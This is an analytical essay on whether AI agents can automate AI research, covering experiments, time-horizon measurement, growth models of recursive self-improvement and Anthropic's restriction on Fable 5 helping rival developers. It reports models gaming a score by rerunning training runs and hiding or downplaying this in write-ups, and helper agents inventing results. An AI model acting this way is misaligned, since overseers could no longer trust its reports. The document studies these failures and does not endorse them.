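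The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were hard to fool. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. AI-written papers have sometimes done better when reviewers did not know that an AI had written them. In 2025, one of three papers from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues reply that conference review is too noisy to establish how good such papers are. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

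The other experiment, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recently published human method that it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to think of a method, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

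On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only what the method contributed, the share fell to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. This result may understate what the model can do, since Anthropic released it with limits on its help with frontier AI research.

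### Choosing a problem

People chose the question in both experiments, so neither is good evidence on whether models can find questions worth asking. The experiments are better evidence on whether models can suggest answers. In the NeurIPS experiment, the human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports large gains on many benchmarks. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release on an unpublished machine-learning problem. It did well at coming up with ideas, rediscovering four of the five key insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers had little time, but they found the model weak at judging which ideas were good.

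METR has since asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that is closer to choosing a problem because it requires deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Anthropic, which sells Mythos Preview, has compared choices on a smaller scale, looking at the next step in a piece of research, and reports a figure of 64 percent for the model. Each step is a single decision within a project that somebody has already chosen, and a series of sensible steps can still produce nothing useful. The score also depends heavily on who judges the choices, because experienced researchers often disagree about which of two research ideas is better.

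### Designing a test

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had good ideas but tested them badly. They used small datasets, often synthetic or picked by hand, and dropped an idea when the result was negative.

A small test often misses a real effect. Suppose a method works, and a study of the right size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, while an agent's smaller study would have only a 30 percent chance. An agent that treats every negative result as final would then discard seven out of ten good ideas. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, so doing this left them with the least interesting ones.

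Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar error when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around the agents after some pilot runs failed. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single run and made sweeping changes that did not fix the main problems. In a rerun of the tables project, GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But Sol's experiments were still too small to answer the question.

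Models can fall short even when they have the right idea in advance. While Epoch AI was finishing its study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it did not mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

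### Running the experiment

The agents did best at engineering. In the NeurIPS experiment they searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People had to fix a bug in the agent software, but otherwise mostly handled setup, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators of the researchers who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

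The best-known measure of this kind of ability is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

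In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

Growth has also sped up. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, a rate that makes it three to four times as long each year. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which makes it ten times as long each year.

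A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human 27 hours, so it cannot do work of that length reliably. If a project consisted of five such tasks and nobody corrected the failures, the model would complete all five only about 3 percent of the time.

METR needed new tasks because models could complete almost all of the old ones. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

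Independent statisticians and bloggers have checked the method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with the early years than for the recent trend, where horizons are well above 30 minutes.

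The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The blogger did not have the data to check this.

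#### Why tasks that are hard to score matter more

Researchers mostly measure time horizons on tasks with a clear right answer, which are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train models. By contrast, it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is worthwhile. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

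A model could therefore have a horizon of several weeks and still be unable to replace a researcher. Results on hard-to-score tasks are less precise, but they are better evidence of whether it could. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on these tasks too, but perform worse on them than on code.

Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research and development, and external testing by METR was consistent with that judgement. The same distinction helps explain this gap, because a model can beat an engineer on a well-defined task and still be worse at the job, which includes working out what the task should be.

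### Reading the result

Both models in Epoch AI's original test exaggerated what they had achieved. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance. This is like rolling a die five times and reporting only the highest roll, which averages about 5.4, compared with 3.5 for a single roll.

Both models wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye cannot tell how much of this was deliberate. Either way, a person would have to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

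The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they hid or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. Epoch AI's agents may have been less honest because they had a score to raise. The NeurIPS agents still drew some bad conclusions. After a few methods had failed, the agent on the tables project concluded that no method of that kind could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

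Models seem better at finding faults in research than at repairing them. The NeurIPS agents had other models review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed the serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all about equally. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Newsroom America reports that METR also found models do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so their criticism may be less reliable on subjects without a standard method.

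### Knowing when to stop

The agents gave up on good ideas too early and held on to weak ones for too long. On the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tables project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and stuck with its negative conclusion, although more than 100 hours remained. It could have started helper agents with no memory of the failed work to try again, but it rarely did.

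Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it started testing its main idea at a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about work from people, who are far slower.

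The experiment may have encouraged some of this behaviour. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed, so reporting a negative result was an obvious alternative. The software bug also forced the agent on the tables project to restart its session 14 times and lose some of its working memory. The agent on the other project had to restart only five times, however, and made much the same mistakes.

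### A lasting bottleneck or the next skill to improve

One reason to think judgement will remain a bottleneck is that the same failures keep appearing. Models from two companies, running in different software, tested ideas badly and did not recover from dead ends. In a separate Epoch AI test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, models such as Claude Opus 4.8 did not get better at a complex board game in 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. A plausible cause is that developers have no quick, automatic way to reward good research judgement. If this view is right, people will keep choosing projects and judging results while agents do more and more of the engineering. The pace of research would then depend on how quickly people can check the agents' work.

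Judgement may instead be the next skill to improve. Mythos Preview found twice as many key insights as a model from earlier the same year, although on only one problem. In the NeurIPS experiment, more reasoning made Opus 4.8's literature review and writing much better but did not fix the main failures. Forecasters have also underestimated models before. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

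Mowshowitz adds that METR, which found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is only weak evidence about models' judgement, because a shortage of good judgement may not slow progress while people still make the main decisions, but could become the main constraint once agents have taken over the rest of the work.

If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could reward models for work that the reviewers rate highly, training judgement in much the same way as they train coding. The reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment rightly rejected the agents' papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would mix AI-written papers with good unpublished papers by people and compare the AI reviewers' ranking with that of human experts.

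In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two new models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its capabilities index. High benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do a research organisation's work, though that work differs from inventing training methods.

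If a new model matched human methods on several projects it had not been trained on, and reported its results accurately, the claim that judgement is a lasting bottleneck would be hard to defend. The claim would be stronger if, for two more years, time horizons grew tenfold a year while scores on such projects hardly moved. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Both groups will need a steady supply of unpublished research, because later models may have memorised the answers to published work, as GPT-6 Astra apparently had with SDPO.

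## Whether the speed-up will compound

If AI help doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays constant, developers make ten years of progress in five. If the faster progress also produces AI systems that are better at research, and these keep raising the pace, the same ten years of progress might take one or two. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is compatible with either outcome.

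### A model of the loop

Economists study this with an equation adapted from the theory of economic growth. Let A be the level of a developer's software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let L be research labour, whether human or AI, and K be experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × (L^a × K^(1 − a))^c

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The part in brackets is total research effort. Each exponent describes one feature of research:

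- a is the weight of labour compared with compute. If a is 0.5, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by about 1.4, and so does doubling compute alone.
- c is the return on doing more research at once. If c is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If c is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If b is 1, the same effort brings only half that percentage once A has doubled.

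Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the percentage improvement per unit of time:

growth rate = A^(−b) × (L^a × K^(1 − a))^c

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that K stays fixed, to isolate the effect of better software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(ac − b), so progress accelerates only if ac is greater than b. Better software speeds up research by enlarging the workforce, which ac measures, but improving it also uses up the easier ideas, which slows research by an amount that depends on b.

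Suppose a = 0.5 and c = 1, so ac is 0.5. If b is 0.4, the exponent is 0.1, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient and progress is twice as fast. If b is 0.6, the exponent is −0.1, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent, so progress is half as fast after ten doublings. Researchers cannot yet measure b precisely enough to tell 0.4 from 0.6.

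Progress can compound slowly. If b is 0.4, A must double about 33 times before the growth rate rises tenfold. If the first doubling took four and a half months, all 33 would take about five years.

K is not fixed in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Software could therefore keep improving quickly even if ac were below b, because new chips would make up for ideas getting harder to find. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This second loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

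### What the published estimates imply

Chan and colleagues use estimates that the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. They report r, which is c divided by b, with compute left out of the equation (a = 1). The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1.

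Across the three subfields, c averages 1.40 and b averages 1.01. Each doubling of A would then raise the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next would take 76 percent as long. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months. This is how Chan and colleagues reach their figure of a year and a half after full automation.

That result depends heavily on leaving out compute. With the same values of b and c, ac exceeds b only if labour's weight, a, is above 0.72. If labour and compute had equal weight, each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 19 percent, and the loop would fade. It is hard to know whether this correction is fair, because computing power and the number of researchers grew together in the historical data. Chan and colleagues accept that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

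They also describe errors that could go the other way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. The estimates may also understate the value of smarter AI researchers, since many mediocre researchers may never match a brilliant one. The measure of labour is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted how many different people had published papers in each subfield.

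Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a METR researcher, approach the problem differently. They ask how much more research a slightly better model has to make possible for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Software efficiency and total research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
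3. Given those two figures, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed to get 15 percent more research done with the newer model. The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they reported in a survey, the gain was only about 9 percent per point.

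The 9 percent is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their own speed-up and because labour is only one part of research effort. But the 15 percent threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that figure is used and the rest of their calculation is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and at 9 percent the loop would already be strong enough for the speed-up to compound. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

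The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, as it did between earlier generations of models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests AI labour is becoming a much larger part of research.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

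*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. The equation above understates this objection because it allows unlimited labour to produce unlimited progress on a fixed number of chips. A million AI researchers sharing one small cluster might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

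Economists measure how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At 1, the value built into the equation above, extra labour always helps, although each addition helps less. Above 1, labour can take the place of compute more easily. Below 1, there is a limit to what labour can do alone. For an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula for research effort is:

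effort = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

L and K are multiples of their present levels. With K at 1, ten times the labour raises effort to 1.82, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If c is 1, the extra labour can at most double the speed of research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when progress explodes in a loop with fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, it explodes when c is greater than b. If the elasticity is exactly 1, it again explodes when ac is greater than b. If the elasticity is below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that last condition implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

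They tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. The four companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that compute would not be a hard limit.

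But experiments on small models may reveal little about large ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments close to the size of the largest models each company could afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because models had grown so fast. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. Their theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

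The data cannot show which version is right, because they consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The error would cancel out if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

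#### Can researchers manage with less compute?

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer chips. They can choose more promising experiments, stop hopeless ones earlier and learn more from small models. If a test at a hundredth of full size became as informative as one at a tenth of full size, the same chips could run ten times as many tests.

More efficient training does not achieve this automatically. Chan and colleagues point out that it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for full-size training runs by the same proportion. If developers use the saved compute to train a larger model, and researchers have to test at some fixed fraction of its size, they can run no more experiments than before. The reply works only if AI researchers keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. Developers already make such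 predictions from very small models, but it is unclear how much further they can go.

The limit of 2 also depends on the starting point. If the world had today's chips but only one, rather slow, AI researcher, the same formula with equal weights would imply that unlimited labour could at most double that person's pace. A company with thousands of researchers would work much more than twice as fast. Equal weights therefore cannot be right for both that world and ours, and no one has shown that they are right for ours.

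Davidson (2026), a Forethought researcher, argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's assessment counts against the most extreme form of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. METR's judgement that no major bottleneck was in sight covers only the next 12 months.

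### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In November 2026, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The inference has three steps:

1. Since training compute did not speed up, better methods, or compute multipliers, must account for all of the extra growth in effective compute. For overall progress to double, compute multipliers must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
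2. Finding compute multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of the increase, or between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about the old rate. The uplift therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts it at perhaps 10.

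Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten full days of thinking, reading and talking for each day that passes outside. That is much more than giving each researcher nine assistants.

The first step is fairly robust. If better methods used to provide half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they provided two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency three- to tenfold. Under these estimates, compute multipliers would have to grow about 2.6 to 3.5 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's range.

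The second step is much more sensitive to its assumption. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, an uplift of about 4 or 5 could make compute multipliers grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If its weight were 0.3, the uplift would have to be between 21 and 39. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, no labour uplift would be large enough. In Kwa's calculation, which uses a different rule, an uplift of about 3.5 is enough to double the pace.

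The growth model allows a rough check of the third step. If b is 0.4, c is 1, labour and compute matter equally, and software efficiency used to triple each year, six months at the faster pace would raise the required uplift from a range of 4 to 9 to a range of about 6 to 22, which includes Cotra's 10. But if b were 1, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, the required uplift would be between 12 and 81, all above Cotra's 10. So either ideas are not getting harder to find that quickly, or something besides AI labour contributed more of the speed-up than Cotra's inference allows.

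Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic staff informally report, but this is weak support because people judge their own speed badly.

#### Superintelligence within a year?

The speed-up would compound if better models sped up researchers more, and those researchers then produced the next improvement sooner. Cotra argues that if this happens, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

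The doubled pace and the tenfold uplift do not show that progress will compound, because a large uplift can occur even when the feedback loop is weak. Suppose the whole tenfold uplift came in the past year, while Anthropic's models gained about 29 points on the company's capabilities index. Labour would then have grown by about 8 percent per point. If labour is half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, effort would have grown by only about 4 percent per point. That is well below the 15 percent threshold, and also below the more generous 7 percent one, assuming Anthropic's index has roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's.

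This check uses a yearly average, which may miss a recent change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that each point on the index has recently been adding more uplift than earlier points did. Uplift might also jump when models take over the last tasks that people still do, because waiting for people would no longer delay the rest of the work, and past averages would then be a poor guide.

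Davidson separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings moved him strongly towards an earlier date for automation, but only moderately towards continued acceleration. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about how much that labour achieves without more compute. He concludes that "It could still go either way."

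### Brakes that more researchers cannot remove

Developers train a model, put it to work and use it to build the next. The growth equation instead treats this loop as continuous, as if each discovery improved the researchers at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it can completely change the result.

He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI had taken over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, there would never be more than four a year, and speed would always stay finite.

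Ord proves that this holds generally for a loop that advances in rounds. However large the finite improvement per round, capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in before that date. If they do, even a fixed improvement per round is enough. Since rounds probably have a minimum length, Ord concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

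Progress can speed up enormously without AI becoming infinitely capable, which nobody expects. If each round of improvement makes software 50 percent better, going from one round a year to one a month raises the yearly improvement from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while rounds got shorter, continue at a steady and very fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off as software approached its limits.

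The time between model generations may have a minimum, partly because training runs can last for months. A developer can use more efficient methods to shorten a run or to train a better model, but using more of the gain for one leaves less for the other. If efficiency rises fourfold, for instance, the developer can halve the length of the run, but the model's effective compute then only doubles.

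Developers might avoid much of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of retraining from scratch. They could also improve the software around the model, sometimes in seconds. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. Ord expects the fastest of them to stop yielding improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

Some algorithms may also work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress was faster at the largest scales. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more compute than the available chips could provide, and historical data would make software look more powerful than it is on its own. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might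 look for different ones.

#### Data and uneven progress

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Forethought replies that better software lets developers get the same ability from less data as well as less compute, so a forecast based on software progress does not assume that the data supply keeps growing. An AI in a data centre that invented a more efficient way of learning could then use it elsewhere.

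This reply is convincing only if developers can keep reducing the amount of data they need. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument, similar to Patel's, that most of the apparent progress in algorithms was really progress in data. AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics and code, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

The loop could also produce only a temporary burst of progress. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within its reach, but then contributes little unless it is replaced by one that can reach higher.

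Something similar happens if AI improves only part of the software. If training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents cut the compute for one almost to zero but leave the other unchanged, total efficiency only doubles. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, agents can at most double its speed, however good they are. These fast gains can look like the start of an explosion. Ord warns more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens to the returns later.

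### How fast and how far progress could go

Forecasters disagree about when research might be automated and what would follow. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8 percent. These forecasts came before most of the evidence from 2026.

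Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts of AI progress are among the fastest, had also expected slower progress. They infer from METR's report that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

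Some of those forecasts do not require progress to compound. One extends the recent pace in a straight line and still predicts an automated researcher by the end of 2027. Another, based on the growth of staff-reported uplift, gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues' full model, which includes further acceleration, gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The date moves later if they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. They have not settled on why their earlier model was wrong, which is a reason for caution about the revised one.

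Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that, after full automation, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. It puts the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 percent. Both estimates use the recent pace of progress from software and chips together as the baseline.

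In the full paper, Davidson and Houlden base the forecast on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research, the penalty for having many researchers work at once, and how far software is from its limits. That distance largely determines how far an explosion could go, because even a strong feedback loop ends when there is little left to improve. It is also especially hard to estimate, since nobody has built software close to the limit.

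Progress could become much faster even if the feedback loop weakens. Davidson expects full automation to bring a large speed-up whether or not further acceleration follows. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast and never accelerates again, which would still produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

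## Restricting outside users: the Claude Fable 5 case

A developer whose models speed up AI research can decide who gets that help, and so influence how fast everyone else advances. Anthropic tried this on June 9, 2026, when it limited how well Claude Fable 5 would help outsiders build frontier models. By the next night it had apologised for hiding the limit, but it kept the limit in place.

### From a hidden limit to a visible one

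Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5, which has more safeguards, went to everyone. In its launch post, Anthropic described safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Separate AI systems called classifiers would screen requests and pass any they flagged to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

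The launch post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card. If a request seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model, Fable 5 would still answer it, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (a model's initial training on huge amounts of text), systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, by using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or by retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected "minimal behavioral impact" on anything else.

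The software developer Jonathon Ready (2026) drew attention to the disclosure in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Willison shared it the next day under the same title. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology to WIRED and a longer explanation for developers. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users rewording a request until it gets through. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with few false positives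 (harmless requests flagged by mistake). Anthropic now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. Companies that build on Claude through its API, the interface for other software, instead get a refusal and the reason for it. They can choose to have another Claude model retry the request.

On June 11, Anthropic published a revised system card that described the fallback instead of hidden weakening and left out the estimate of how much traffic the safeguard would affect. Anthropic also removed a sentence that had justified the limit by saying that recent models could accelerate their own development, but it kept its concern about speeding up less careful developers. It had originally promised not to affect "the vast majority of coding work", but now said it expected no effect on the vast majority of AI development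 and research. This is a stronger assurance, because a classifier is most likely to make mistakes on AI research.

Anthropic's explanation suggests that the visible classifier flags more traffic than the hidden one would have, because it has to leave less room for evasion. Outsiders cannot tell how much more without a new estimate.

### Anthropic's reasons

The reasoning goes back to section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), where the company considered how it might add to global risk even if its own models were safe. Other developers could train on Claude's answers, learn from leaks, or study Anthropic's models. They could also benefit from the investment and chip production that Anthropic's commercial success encourages. They might then build models as dangerous as Anthropic's without equally strong safeguards.

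Anthropic concluded that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, and listed reasons for each possibility in a footnote. Faster progress leaves researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and it gives governments less time to respond. But it might help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. It might also bring advanced AI before chips become plentiful enough to allow even faster progress, and while developers still use training methods similar to today's, which Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals.

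This is a weak basis for the restriction. The routes that Anthropic listed in February do not include customers using Claude as a research assistant, which is what the June safeguard limits. If the effect of speeding up the whole field is unclear, the argument for the safeguard depends on which developers it slows down. The argument is strongest for developers that are catching up and take fewer precautions than Anthropic.

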